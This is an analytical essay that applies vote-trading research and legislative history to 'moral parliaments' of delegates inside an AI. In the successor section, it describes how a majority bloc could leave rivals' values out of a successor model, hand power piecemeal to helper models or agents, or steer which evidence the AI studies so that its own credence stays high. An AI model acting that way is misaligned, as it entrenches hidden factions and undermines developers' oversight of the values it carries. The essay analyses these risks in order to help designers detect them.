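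Requiring unanimity removes much of this uncertainty. Anesi and Seidmann show that it leads to a single set of expected payoffs and no waste, because no majority can make a member worse off without its consent. But if only one member has a veto, that member ends up with almost everything, as Nunnari shows in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*. The other members' patience slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

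### A bloc with nothing to sell

The pacts so far unite delegates that disagree. Delegate 1 dislikes proposal 2 and supports it only to get its own proposal passed, which gives delegate 3 a chance to draw it away from the pact. When the members of a majority agree on every issue, they don't need a pact, and outsiders have no such chance to divide them.

A vote on the losing side is never pivotal, because switching it would only increase the winner's margin. A bloc that loses every vote therefore has no pivotal vote to sell. Delegate 3 was in this position while the pact held, but could still offer to replace delegate 2's vote, because delegate 1 wanted to pass proposal 1 without accepting proposal 2. If delegates 1 and 2 had both liked both proposals, delegate 3 would have had nothing to offer either of them. A bloc can be permanently excluded most simply when the majority agrees on every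 proposal, which requires no bargaining.

Miller's later paper shows how much depends on whether the same delegates lose each time. Suppose 100 delegates vote on two issues, and the winning side has 60 votes on each. Delegates that win one issue and lose the other would prefer to reverse both results if they care more about the issue they lose. The last column shows how many such delegates are needed to form a majority with those that lose both.

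| How the two votes line up | Win both | Win one, lose one | Lose both | Needed to reverse both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same delegates lose both | 60 | 0 | 40 | Impossible |
| Halfway between same and unrelated | 48 | 24 | 28 | 23 of 24 |
| Unrelated | 36 | 48 | 16 | 35 of 48 |
| No delegate loses both | 20 | 80 | 0 | 51 of 80 |

The average delegate wins 60 per cent of the time in every row, so an AI's developers could not detect permanent exclusion from average satisfaction and would have to track each value system's record separately. The difference between the rows also grows with the number of issues. After five such votes, about 1 per cent of delegates have lost all five if opinions are unrelated, compared with 40 per cent if the same delegates always lose.

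When divisions shift, even a delegate that loses every vote can benefit from other delegates' trades. In the row with unrelated opinions, 24 delegates win only the first issue and 24 win only the second. If 11 from each group swap votes, both results flip to 51 to 49. The 16 delegates that lost both issues now win both without trading anything.

### When moral theories divide the same way

Close variants of one theory are the most likely to form a majority that agrees on everything. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. When a decision doesn't change how many people exist, the two rankings are identical, because the average is the total divided by a fixed number. Their delegates would disagree about creating new people but would vote together on most everyday decisions.

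A designer who gives equal seats to every theory on a list can create a permanent majority by listing one family of theories in more detail than the others. Suppose the list contains three versions of utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics, each with 20 per cent of the seats. The three utilitarian theories could have a 60 per cent majority on nearly every issue that divides them from the other two. If seats follow credence, as in Newberry and Ord's proposal, dividing a theory into variants doesn't add seats, because the variants share the credence that the theory would have had.

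Kira's parliament had more varied divisions. The Human Welfare delegates were in the minority on pork but in the majority on clams, and the Animal Welfare delegates were the other way round. Only the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates were on the winning side both times, and they were far from a majority.

The kinds of decisions an AI faces can matter as much as its mix of theories. An AI that mostly allocates medical resources might face the same conflict between total benefit and individual rights hundreds of times, while a general assistant would probably face a wider range of disagreements. Developers could estimate the risk of a permanent majority before deployment by having each delegate vote on a large sample of realistic decisions and counting how often each value system lost.

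### Memory, contracts and elections

Some proposals, such as *Automated Parliaments*, would make each delegate a separate AI. These delegates would differ from human legislators in ways that mostly make coalitions last longer.

Human politicians can rarely prove that they will keep a promise. If software delegates can inspect each other's code, or if the parliament's software enforces their contracts, a pact can be binding as soon as they make it. The same technology could enforce an agreement to pass all three proposals, so it doesn't by itself favour narrow majorities. But two delegates can each get 3 from a narrow pact and only 1 from the broad agreement, so unless the procedure requires wider consent, they have a reason to sign the narrow pact before anyone can stop them.

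Commitments can also make negotiations tougher. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies negotiations in which each party can declare in advance that it will reject any offer below a certain level. A software delegate might be able to make such a declaration impossible to withdraw. A delegate whose vote the majority needs could use this to demand more, but a bloc whose votes aren't needed would gain nothing from the threat.

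A contributor to the forum discussion suggested that delegates could trade changes to their own values instead of promises, but worried about a slippery slope. If delegates 1 and 2 each came to value the other's proposal as its own, neither would still be tempted to desert their pact. Delegate 3 might have been able to break a pact based on promises, but it would now face a permanent majority that agreed on everything.

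Delegates with perfect memory could more easily punish broken promises, even after thousands of sessions. They would also soon notice that Newberry and Ord's lottery was only pretended. If an option with 60 per cent of the votes had a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would win twenty times in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts. Delegates who saw the larger side win twenty such votes in a row would know that the majority was deciding.

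Elections regularly change who sits in a human legislature, which limits how long even durable coalitions can last. An AI's parliament has no outside voters. The closest equivalent to an election is a change in the AI's credences, which would redistribute the seats. That protects minorities only if the majority can't influence the change. A bloc that controlled which moral arguments the AI studied, or which evidence it gathered, could help keep its own credence high.

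### Voting rivals out of the successor

A majority can make its position much more secure if it can decide who gets to vote. Sonin, Egorov and Acemoglu (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs*, note that in many groups the current members set the rules for admitting and excluding others. Anyone who supports an exclusion today must therefore consider what the remaining members will do with their new power.

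Suppose three blocs have 45, 30 and 25 seats, and a majority of the seats can expel a bloc. The blocs with 45 and 30 seats could expel the smallest. But the bloc with 45 would then have a majority of the remaining 75 seats and could expel its partner, so the bloc with 30 should refuse. For the same reason, the smallest bloc should refuse to join either of the others in an expulsion, so all three blocs stay.

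*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) shows that this pattern is general under certain conditions. An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that enough members prefer are unstable. Members can also block good reforms because they fear the changes that would follow. The full results assume that preferences don't form certain kinds of cycles, so they don't determine what happens among the three delegates with values 5 and −2.

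The protection also depends on how many seats each bloc has. If the blocs have 40, 30 and 30 seats, the two smaller ones can safely expel the largest, because neither would then have the majority needed to expel the other. Binding contracts help delegates trade, but they weaken the protection further by making it safer to exclude a rival. In the parliament with 45, 30 and 25 seats, the largest bloc could guarantee its partner a permanent place, which would remove the partner's only reason to refuse to expel the third bloc.

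When an AI builds its own successor, its delegates can do this by leaving the rival's values out. Participants in the Boston workshops raised this danger and called it the problem of ensemble stability. The workshops were part of MIRIx, a programme of local groups supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

Another contributor replied that this is almost the same as forming an irreversible majority bloc. The two differ if delegates believe that lotteries decide their votes. Suppose a value system has 35 per cent of the votes and faces 100 future decisions. With a separate lottery for each, it can expect to win about 35 and is almost certain to win some. If a single lottery decides whose values go into the successor, it has a 35 per cent chance of winning all 100 and a 65 per cent chance of winning none. The expected number of wins is the same, but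 a value system that badly needs to win at least a few decisions would much prefer separate lotteries.

The workshop participants also considered a special rule for building successors. They thought the rule would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which would be hard to write. An AI can hand over power without replacing itself all at once. It might train a helper model, rewrite the instructions for its own planning software, or give a long-running task to another agent. A majority could approve each of these as a routine decision and choose versions that reflect only its own values. The excluded delegates would keep their seats and votes, but the parliament would decide less and less.

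## Laboratory experiments with human committees

Most models of vote trading assume that delegates find and make every profitable trade. Economists have tested this on people, mainly students, by assigning each participant a value for every issue and paying them according to the results. Like an AI's delegates, these participants act on values a designer gave them.

### How often committees fell into the trap

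Riker and Brams showed theoretically that a series of profitable trades can leave everyone worse off. McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980), in *Vote trading*, tested for this in 90 experiments with groups of three or five people. Participants could make binding trades in 18 of the experiments. In nine of those 18, the group first traded to a Pareto-inferior outcome. Five of the nine groups later moved to a Pareto-optimal outcome, while the other four ended at a Pareto-inferior one.

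Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, describe two ways in which groups escaped Pareto-inferior outcomes. Sometimes everyone agreed to cancel all the trades, and sometimes a majority imposed the outcome it liked best. An imposed outcome can also be Pareto optimal, so the count of groups that escaped includes any that did so at one member's expense.

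In other experiments, participants talked freely and nothing was final until a majority signed a card. Six of the seven three-person groups reached an equitable outcome. The results for five-person groups fitted the competitive solution, a theory in which possible coalitions compete for the members they need. But McKelvey and Ordeshook could not replicate this result in *Some experimental results that fail to support the competitive solution* (1983), so a designer shouldn't rely on the theory to predict which delegates will form a coalition.

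### Five bills or one complete outcome

Forty-two of the 90 experiments used games that had a Condorcet winner. McKelvey and Ordeshook, in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core for Majority Rule Voting*, give the values for one of these games, with five people and five bills:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if A passes | 10 | −2 | 4 | −8 | −5 |
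| Value if B passes | −2 | 10 | −8 | 4 | −5 |
| Value if C passes | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −4 |
| Value if D passes | 4 | −5 | 3 | −5 | −10 |
| Value if E passes | 5 | −4 | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| *Total with no trades (C and E pass)* | 10 | 1 | 13 | 5 | −8 |
| *Total after 1 and 2 trade (A, B, C and E pass)* | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1 | −18 |

The outcome without trades is the Condorcet winner. Persons 1 and 2 can each gain 8 by supporting each other's favourite bill, which leaves the other three worse off. Those three are a majority, but the rules did not let a committee reconsider a bill once a majority had signed an agreement on it.

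Only four of 14 committees reached the Condorcet winner in this game and a mirror-image version of it. McKelvey and Ordeshook then changed the values so that Person 1 no longer gained from the trade with Person 2, but only six of 14 committees reached it. Across all 42 experiments, 19 committees reached the Condorcet winner.

The result changed when committees had to choose among complete outcomes. McKelvey and Ordeshook listed 26 of the 32 possible combinations of the five bills and asked seven new committees to pick one. All seven picked the Condorcet winner. McKelvey and Ordeshook suggest that participants who deal with bills separately tend to focus on trades between pairs and overlook the overall result.

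This supports giving an AI's delegates a final vote on the whole set of decisions, but seven committees are a small sample. In a different game with 14 complete outcomes, only about 60 per cent of 30 committees chose the Condorcet winner. Some participants seemed to assume that a majority could overturn any outcome, so they settled for a good deal before finding the one that no majority would overturn.

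### Swapping ballots on a screen

In a study that appeared in 2021, Casella and Palfrey tested their own theory of vote trading. The 2017 draft by Casella and Palfrey describes 85 students in committees of five, who traded over two or three issues. In the game with two issues, each participant earned points for every issue that went their way:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
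|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 49 if it passes | 29 if it fails | 29 if it fails | 12 if it passes | 12 if it fails |
| Issue B | 12 if it passes | 12 if it fails | 49 if it fails | 29 if it passes | 49 if it passes |

Everyone could see this table, the votes each person held, and what the results would be if voting took place immediately. A participant could offer a vote on one issue in exchange for a vote on another. If someone accepted, the computer showed the person who made the offer how the swap would change the results, and that person could confirm or reject it. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten seconds added after every swap, and then the computer cast everyone's votes. Committees kept the same members for three rounds with two issues or five rounds with three issues, but everyone got their original votes back before each round.

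Without trading, A fails and B passes. The theory predicts that voters 1 and 3 will swap votes to reverse both results, and that voters 2 and 4 will then swap to restore the original results, which leaves a stable allocation. In the two games with three issues, the theory predicts three or four swaps.

| | Two issues | Three issues, game 1 | Three issues, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of swaps per round | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
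| Rounds that ended at a stable allocation | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Swaps that immediately benefited both traders | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| The same figure for simulated random swaps | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Across the three games, about 67 per cent of rounds ended at a stable allocation, and more than 80 per cent ended no more than one swap away. Some of this stability could have arisen by chance. A random swap often gives the winning side a spare vote. In the game with two issues, a spare vote is enough to rule out further profitable swaps, and a single random swap has at least a 30 per cent chance of producing stability. Still, participants reached stable allocations more often than simulated random traders did. In all 29 cases where the theory predicted that participants would gain or lose votes, the average change was in the predicted direction.

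### Why people hoarded votes

The individual swaps fit the theory much less well. In each game, more than 40 per cent of swaps left both traders' payoffs unchanged because the votes were not pivotal. The short-sighted traders in Casella and Palfrey's theory have no reason to make these swaps.

Many of them may have been mistakes. But participants also moved votes towards the issues they valued most more often than chance would explain, even when this didn't change a result. The table shows why that can make sense. Voter 5 starts with 61 points, the maximum, but would drop to 0 if voters 1 and 3 made their swap. Voter 5 can prevent this by giving voter 2 a vote on A in return for a vote on B. Neither result changes, but B now has four votes in favour and one against. Voter 3 could no longer defeat B by trading with voter 1, so their swap wouldn't be worth making.

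A short-sighted trader wouldn't trade for this protection, so the hoarding is evidence against the assumption that people look only one step ahead. But it doesn't show that participants could predict a whole sequence of trades. Only about 4 to 6 per cent of swaps led to a final outcome that both traders preferred to the one in place when they made the swap. In the games with three issues, swaps that led to losses were more than twice as common. Participants also tended to stop trading once no pair could gain immediately, even if they could still have collected more votes on their favourite issues. Casella and Palfrey conclude that people probably hoarded votes as a precaution.

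Spare votes made results harder to overturn. In all three games, the most common final outcome was the one that voting without trades would have produced, which was also the Condorcet winner, although the theory predicted a different outcome in one of the games with three issues. Software delegates that followed the theory more closely than these students did would change more results, and could therefore do more harm to delegates outside their trades.

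### Buying votes for money

Casella and colleagues also tested their model of a market in which one voter buys enough votes to control the decision. Participants knew their own preferences but not the others', and they bought and sold votes in a continuous auction.

One person gained control less often than the model predicted, but the frequency rose with practice and reached 80 per cent in late rounds of the smaller markets. Prices started too high and fell as participants gained experience. Delegates inside an AI might trade thousands of times, so the later rounds are probably a better guide to how they would behave.

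Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, compared an open market with bargaining between two leaders. In both cases, a side with three votes faced a side with two over a single decision. In the market, five people traded separately, and each had a random stake between 1 and 100. In the bargaining game, one person represented each side and held all its votes. The theory predicted opposite errors:

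| | Two leaders | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| How often the minority should win to maximise total value | 50% | 22.5% |
| How often the theory predicts it will win | 25% | 52.5% |
| Total value without trading, as a share of the maximum | 75% | 95% |
| Predicted total value with trading | 94% | 84% |

The results agreed with the theory on both points. Over the last 15 of 25 rounds, trading between leaders produced more total value than majority rule in all four sessions, and the open market produced less in all six. The leaders' main mistake was to trade too little. When the minority had more at stake, its leader bought the decision only 57 per cent of the time. Only four of 91 purchases were made by a minority with less at stake.

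This comparison favours the leaders, though. Each leader's stake was one random number between 1 and 100, so the minority had the larger stake half the time, and majority rule left a lot of room for improvement. In the market, each side's stake was the sum of its members' stakes, so the larger side usually had the larger stake. The experimenters used a single number for each leader to keep participants busy, since adding up several members' stakes would have reduced the predicted frequency of trades from 25 to about 10 per cent. The leaders and the market achieved similar shares of the maximum total value. The experiment shows that leaders can improve on majority rule, but not how much better they would do than a market facing the same decisions.

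There is still a good reason to let one representative trade for each bloc, because a leader who counts the whole bloc's losses won't sell a vote cheaply and leave the other members worse off. With only two blocs, nobody is left outside the trade, but with three or more, two leaders can make trades that harm a third, just as individual delegates can. The arrangement should work best when a bloc's delegates share one value system, because a leader of a mixed coalition might favour some members over others. It still gives a minority limited help, since in theory the minority's leader buys the decision only if the minority's stake is at least twice the majority's.

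### Favours without contracts

Delegates can also trade informally, by supporting one another's proposals and hoping for support in return. Fischbacher and Schudy studied this with three people and three proposals like those in the earlier examples, each worth 6 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the other two. Everyone gains 2 if all three pass, but two sponsors can gain 4 each by passing only their own two proposals.

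The committee first voted on a package of all three proposals, which any member could veto anonymously. After a veto, members voted on the proposals one at a time by majority rule, in an order they already knew. They couldn't communicate or sign contracts, and the experimenters formed new committees for each of the 12 rounds. Selfish members would have rejected every proposal in the separate votes, so they should have accepted the package. Many did not:

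| | Open ballot | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages that failed | 64% | 48% |
| How often the member whose proposal came first used the veto | 47% | 25% |
| How often each of the others used it | about 16% | about 20% |
| Expected points after a veto: sponsor of the first proposal | 7.5 | 5.96 |
| Sponsor of the second | 5.37 | 4.89 |
| Sponsor of the third | 2.27 | 3.11 |

The package benefited every member, giving each 6 points, including their starting points. With an open ballot, the sponsor of the first proposal could expect to do better by vetoing it, and participants gradually learned this. Their use of the veto rose from about 20 per cent in early rounds to about 70 per cent in late ones, which made the package less likely to survive.

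The order of the proposals mattered because members had more reason to do favours while their own proposals were still to come. In sessions without a package vote, 67 per cent of members who would lose from the first proposal voted for it under an open ballot, compared with 40 per cent for the second and 15 per cent for the third. Under a secret ballot, the figures were 35, 22 and 10 per cent.

Secret ballots helped protect the package by making it harder to repay a supporter, but they also discouraged useful favours. When no package was available, committees passed an average of 1.75 proposals with open ballots and 1.14 with secret ones, and each passed proposal added 2 points to the group's total. Making an AI's ballots secret to prevent vote buying might also prevent some beneficial trades.

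### A chair who chooses the order

In a follow-up paper, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let one member, the chair, choose the order of the three proposals but not change or combine them. Chairs put their own proposal first in 61 per cent of rounds and last in 8 per cent, and more of them put it first as they gained experience.

The member in last place often punished the chair for going first. With a secret ballot, only 19 per cent of these members supported a chair's proposal when it came first, compared with 48 per cent when an ordinary member's proposal came first. With an open ballot, the figures were 60 and 76 per cent. Members in second place were more willing to support the chair, perhaps because they hoped for help with the next vote. Their support was often enough to pass the chair's proposal, so the chair still benefited from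 going first.

Chairs did not take everything they could. Under a secret ballot, those who had won the first vote supported the third proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for other members in the same position. Software delegates might be less generous. An AI's planning component could favour one value system by deciding which questions the parliament considers first, even if it had no control over the proposals. Choosing the order at random would stop any value system from always going first, but whichever went first would still have an advantage in that session.

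### From students to software delegates

The experiments are most useful for testing trading rules. Their findings about favours are harder to apply to software delegates, because people sometimes repay help when they have nothing to gain from it. Whether delegates would do the same probably depends on how developers trained them.

None of these studies could show whether a majority becomes permanent. Fischbacher and Schudy changed the committees every round to stop participants from building reputations. Casella and Palfrey kept committees together for at most five rounds. No participant could use a win in one round to take away someone else's vote in the next, as a bloc might do when an AI builds its successor.

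The stakes were also small. Participants earned an average of about $36 in the ballot-swapping experiment and about 14 euros in the package experiment. People who can lose only a few dollars may take risks that a delegate would refuse if a decision counted as a moral catastrophe under its value system. Participants also made many mistakes. In Casella and Palfrey's statistical model, between 40 and 50 per cent of swaps are due to chance.

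Developers could repeat these experiments with their own delegates and remove some of the limits by keeping the same five delegates together for thousands of rounds and letting them make lasting pacts. They could then record whether the same delegates kept losing.

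## Vote trading observed in legislatures

Members of real legislatures, unlike paid students in experiments, bargain with one another for years over decisions they care about. But researchers don't know what each member wants and can seldom see the deals. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, explain that both sides have reason to hide a trade, because voters and allies expect legislators to vote in line with their stated views.

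Members of the US Congress from farm districts are said to have voted for food stamps, which help poor households buy food, in return for urban members' votes for farm subsidies. *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*, a case study of this exchange, finds many anecdotes from members of all kinds that they struck such deals. But anecdotes can't show how common vote trading is, so researchers look for evidence of it in voting records.

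### Votes that a member's own interests don't explain

Thomas Stratmann developed an influential test for vote trading in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting* (1992), using votes on farm bills in the House of Representatives. To look for a possible deal between members from dairy districts and members from sugar districts, he first predicts each member's vote on dairy from characteristics such as party and the local economy, as if nobody traded. He then checks whether that prediction helps explain the same member's vote on sugar, after allowing for the member's own interest in sugar. If likely dairy supporters vote for sugar more often than their own districts would suggest, a trade is a plausible reason.

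Stratmann found this pattern among members who represented different farm products. In *Logrolling in the US Congress* (1995), he extended the work to farm, labour and urban interests and concluded that vote-trading agreements were widespread.

The test is designed to detect deals between whole sectors, so it can miss a bargain among three or four members. It can also wrongly count a shared outlook as a trade, since a member from a dairy district may simply approve of farm subsidies in general.

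### School friends in Congress

Lauren Cohen and Christopher Malloy, in *Friends in High Places* (2014), studied US senators who had attended the same universities and so probably knew each other. They treated a vote as important to a senator if it affected an industry with at least one listed company in the senator's state. School networks influenced voting nearly 60 per cent as much as state-level considerations did, and their influence was strongest when votes were most valuable.

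In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) applied a similar idea to about 2.5 million House votes from 2005 to 2015. They counted two members as connected if they had graduated from the same institution within four years of each other. Former classmates may agree about a bill without any deal, so the researchers compared each member's votes on different motions about the same bill. A member was more likely to vote yes when most of their school contacts did. This effect was about a seventh as strong as that of the party leadership, but stronger than that of colleagues on the member's committees.

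If members are trading, they should follow their friends mainly on votes they care little about. Battaglini and colleagues took a member's main interest to be the topic of most of the bills that member sponsored. They report that school contacts had 55 times as much influence when a vote mattered neither to the member nor to the party as when it mattered to both. That ratio is misleading because they measured effects in standard deviations, which makes any rare situation look unimportant. Only about 1 per cent of votes concerned a member's main topic. A rough correction using the averages in the paper lowers the ratio to between five and ten. Even this smaller ratio may not reflect trading, because a member with no stake in a vote might copy a trusted friend without expecting anything back.

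Battaglini and colleagues also found that when one member supported another, the second returned the support more than 90 per cent of the time. But they counted a vote as support whenever a member voted the same way as a contact who cared more about the topic, so two friends who agree on most things would appear to support each other constantly.

Members at the centre of this network were no better than others at getting their own bills through Congress, but they were more likely to win promotion, for example to a powerful committee or the party leadership. This was true of members who gave support as well as those who received it. It suggests that vote trading can help people gain positions of power even when it doesn't help them pass laws, though the favours may not have caused the promotions. If an AI's parliament had similar positions, such as a chair who chose the order of votes, delegates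 could exchange favours for them and gain an advantage that outlasted any one trade.

### Looking for returned votes

Guerrero and Matter searched for trades across all of Congress, using more than 9 million votes cast over 40 years. They first estimated each legislator's political position from votes with lopsided results, where there is little reason to trade. Then, among votes decided by a margin of five or fewer, they identified members who voted yes when their positions predicted a no. If the bill's sponsor or a co-sponsor had done the same for one of that member's bills, and both stood to gain, Guerrero and Matter counted the two votes as a trade.

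| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Members who appeared to trade | 37% | 31% |
| Bills affected | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Traded votes, as a share of all votes | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Share of traded votes that crossed party lines | 63% | 42% |
| Votes traded by an average pair of partners | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Average years between the votes in a trade | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Legislators returned votes only slightly more often than they would have if their unexpected votes had been random errors. On a scale where 0 is the random level and 1 is the maximum, the Senate averaged 0.019 and the House 0.008.

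The share of traded votes is tiny partly because the method covers only yes votes on close decisions. It also misses packages, deals between groups and favours done before a bill reaches a vote. But Guerrero and Matter acknowledge that they can't tell which apparent trades are real. A gap of more than four years between a favour and its return makes coincidence a serious possibility.

The figures show little sign of lasting partnerships. The average pair traded about two votes, one in each direction, over their whole time in Congress. Many of the trades were between members of opposing parties, so they can't simply have been a way for a majority to stay united.

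Trading fell sharply in the most recent Congresses in the data, when the parties were very far apart. Guerrero and Matter suggest that trade can help overcome political deadlock only up to a certain level of division. If the same is true of an AI's delegates, trading may not help a minority when it most needs help.

### The tariff of 1930

The Smoot-Hawley tariff raised US import duties at the start of the Great Depression and became a famous example of logrolling. It began with Herbert Hoover's promise in the 1928 presidential campaign to protect farmers from foreign competition. Republican leaders in Congress turned this into a bill that also raised duties on industrial goods.

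*The Institutional Determinants of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (Dye and Sicotte, 2010) traces the tariff bill through each stage. The House passed it in May 1929 under a rule that let Republican leaders limit amendments. In the Senate, Democrats and progressive Republicans from farm states rewrote the bill, raising farm duties and lowering many others. In March 1930 Reed Smoot, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, organised a counter-attack. Opponents accused him of assembling a coalition of sugar, timber, oil, cement and glass interests.

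Smoot had a personal stake in the deal. His home state, Utah, grew sugar beet and faced tough competition from Cuban sugar, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In a passage quoted by the Carolina Journal, the economic historian Douglas Irwin wrote that Smoot persuaded nine senators to change their votes on sugar in return for higher duties on the other four products.

Irwin and Kroszner (1996), in *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, tested the accusation on Senate votes about the five products. For four of them, the strength of the relevant industries in a senator's state helped to predict the vote. Cement did not fit this pattern, so they left it out when they applied Stratmann's test. They found that senators whose states had unrelated interests had formed logrolling coalitions that succeeded in raising duties.

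Dye and Sicotte repeated the analysis and compared votes before and after the counter-attack began. They also found trading, again with cement as the exception. The gap between Republican and Democratic votes narrowed, which suggests that some of the deals were with Democrats. If Smoot had relied mainly on party discipline, the gap should have widened.

### Whether Congress got a tariff it wanted

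The Senate passed the final bill by 44 votes to 42, with five Democrats in favour and eleven Republicans against. Unless many of the 44 were repaying favours, they preferred the bill to the existing tariff, so not every member would have voted to undo it.

But the last vote was only between the new bill and the law of 1922. A few months earlier, majorities in the same Senate had voted amendment by amendment for a tariff that mainly helped farmers. Nobody knows whether that version would have beaten the final one in a direct vote. Dye and Sicotte think the reversals are a sign that majority rule is unstable when a bill covers many issues, and that different rules could easily have produced a different tariff.

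The progressive Republicans fared worst. They wanted a tariff revision to help farmers and helped start the bargaining, but others formed the winning coalition. Irwin, in a passage quoted by Econlib, calls their strategy a huge miscalculation. They underestimated the resistance to cutting industrial duties, came to regret the result and voted against the bill when they could no longer stop it.

The sugar duty also shows that a separate vote can lead to a lower rate. The House had approved a duty of 2.4 cents a pound, compared with about 1.76 under the old law, and Smoot's trade secured 2 cents in the Senate. While a committee from both chambers was settling the differences, the House voted on sugar alone and accepted the Senate's 2 cents. Republican leaders had earlier used the limits on amendments to prevent a separate vote on sugar.

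### How much logrolling explains

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1935 that the whole tariff was a grand logroll, in which each legislator did not oppose the others' demands for protection in return for the same treatment. Robert Pastor replied in 1980 that the final votes mostly followed party lines, as one would expect if Republicans were simply carrying out a protectionist programme.

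Later statistical studies disagreed in much the same way. The economist Anthony O'Brien, who co-wrote a study favouring the party explanation, stresses that House Republicans backed the final bill overwhelmingly and House Democrats opposed it by ten to one. He also reports that ten of the 15 Democrats who voted for it came from Louisiana or Florida and represented sugar or citrus interests, which hints at local bargaining.

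Irwin and Kroszner objected that a final vote on a package is a poor test for vote trading, because members have already put their bargains into the bill by then, and a senator whose state gains from one duty and loses from another may simply vote with the party. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the trades had a large effect. Dye and Sicotte found that Smoot's coalition restored only part of the industrial protection that the Senate had removed. The committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills restored more, and produced rates close to those the original committees proposed.

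*Reexamining the Origins of the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act* places the cause even earlier, arguing that manufacturing states demanded a general tariff increase and that Republicans added agriculture in 1928 to win the election and prevent a rural revolt.

These accounts can mostly be reconciled. Industries and their allies traded votes over particular duties, party leaders controlled the stages at which they could enforce those trades, and party loyalty accounted for most of the final votes. Trading probably changed some duties more than it changed the tariff as a whole. O'Brien cites an official estimate that the new rates would have raised the average duty on the taxed imports of 1928 from 38.5 to 41.1 per cent.

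The coalition behind the tariff soon broke up. Republicans lost control of Congress over the next two elections, and both Smoot and Willis Hawley, the bill's sponsor in the House, lost their seats. In 1934 Congress gave the president power to negotiate lower tariffs with other countries. Irwin (1997) argues in *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* that the international depression led Congress to hand over this power. After the change, legislators could no longer trade votes on many individual duties.

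### Northern Ireland under one party

Northern Ireland had its own parliament within the United Kingdom from 1921 to 1972, and the Ulster Unionist Party governed throughout. The party never held fewer than 32 of the 52 seats in the lower house. About two thirds of the population were Protestants, most of whom wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and about a third were Catholics, most of whom wanted a united Ireland. Few people voted for the other side's parties, so elections didn't change which party governed.

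Vote trading did little to keep the Unionists in power. They could pass any bill on their own, so the Nationalists, who represented most Catholic voters, had no pivotal votes to trade. Nationalist members also boycotted the parliament at times, but attending regularly would not have given them a majority to bargain with. Historians often cite a 1931 law protecting wild birds as the Nationalists' only legislative success in half a century.

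The electoral system mattered more, though mostly by discouraging splits among Unionists. Under proportional representation in 1925, the governing party fell to 32 seats as independent Unionists and Labour candidates did well. The government then switched to single-member districts, and in 1929 the party won 37 seats. Most of its gains came from small parties rather than from Nationalists. A divided majority would have given the Nationalists their best chance to trade votes, so the new system probably hurt them even though it barely changed their seat count.

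Still, the Unionists had won a majority under proportional representation too. The fixed division over the union and majority rule in parliament were enough to keep them in power. They lost it only when the British government suspended the parliament in 1972, after several years of violence.

### Switzerland's shared executive

Switzerland's coalition lasted almost as long, but it brought the main rival parties into government together. The Federal Council, the country's executive, has seven members. From 1959 to 2003, the Free Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats held two seats each, and the Swiss People's Party held one (some under earlier names for part of that time). Together, the four parties won about 70 to 85 per cent of the vote.

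No law required this division of seats. Parliament elects the councillors one at a time by majority vote, and the parties of the centre and right had enough votes to exclude the Social Democrats. But Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national referendum on a new law, and constitutional amendments always go to the voters, so a large party outside the government could have campaigned against one law after another. Many political scientists regard this threat as a main reason why the parties shared power.

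The parties also had something to trade. A pension reform that voters approved in 1995 gave parents credit for years spent raising children, which the left wanted, and raised the retirement age for women, which the right wanted. Class, religion and language divided people along different lines, so opponents on one issue could be partners on another. Trading made the arrangement worth keeping, but the majority would have had less reason to include the Social Democrats if that party had been unable to block anything.

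Membership did not bring equal influence. The Social Democrats had two votes out of seven, and in 1983 parliament rejected their official candidate for one of their seats. The party considered leaving the government but decided to stay. Parties outside the four had no seat.

The formula was also slow to reflect changes in the vote. Support for the Swiss People's Party rose from about 12 per cent in 1991 to 27 per cent in 2003, while support for the Christian Democrats fell to 14 per cent. Parliament transferred a seat from the Christian Democrats to the People's Party only then, after the People's Party had threatened to go into opposition. In a moral parliament, a custom of sharing important posts could similarly persist long after the AI's credences had changed.

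Comparing two countries can't isolate the cause, since they differed in many other ways. But members of both parliaments dealt with each other repeatedly over many issues, and the potential losers could block the majority only in Switzerland. How long a coalition lasts therefore doesn't show whether it protects minorities or shuts them out.

### What carries over to an AI's delegates

Delegates inside one AI would also deal with each other repeatedly, probably far more often than legislators do. The apparent partners in Guerrero and Matter's data waited more than four years for a favour to be returned, whereas a delegate might return one within seconds. That would make informal promises easier to keep. Delegates would have many issues to trade over, though the Northern Ireland case suggests that this helps little if one division decides nearly every vote.

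Delegates inside an AI don't face elections like those that broke up the tariff coalition and eventually forced a change in the Swiss formula. In Congress, a friendship or a grudge ends when a member leaves, but these delegates could keep theirs until developers replaced them, perhaps all at once.

Delegates also have no election campaigns to pay for and no home-state industries, so the outside money involved in a tariff bill has no direct equivalent. A company could still favour its own interests by choosing which value systems got seats, but it wouldn't need vote trading for that.

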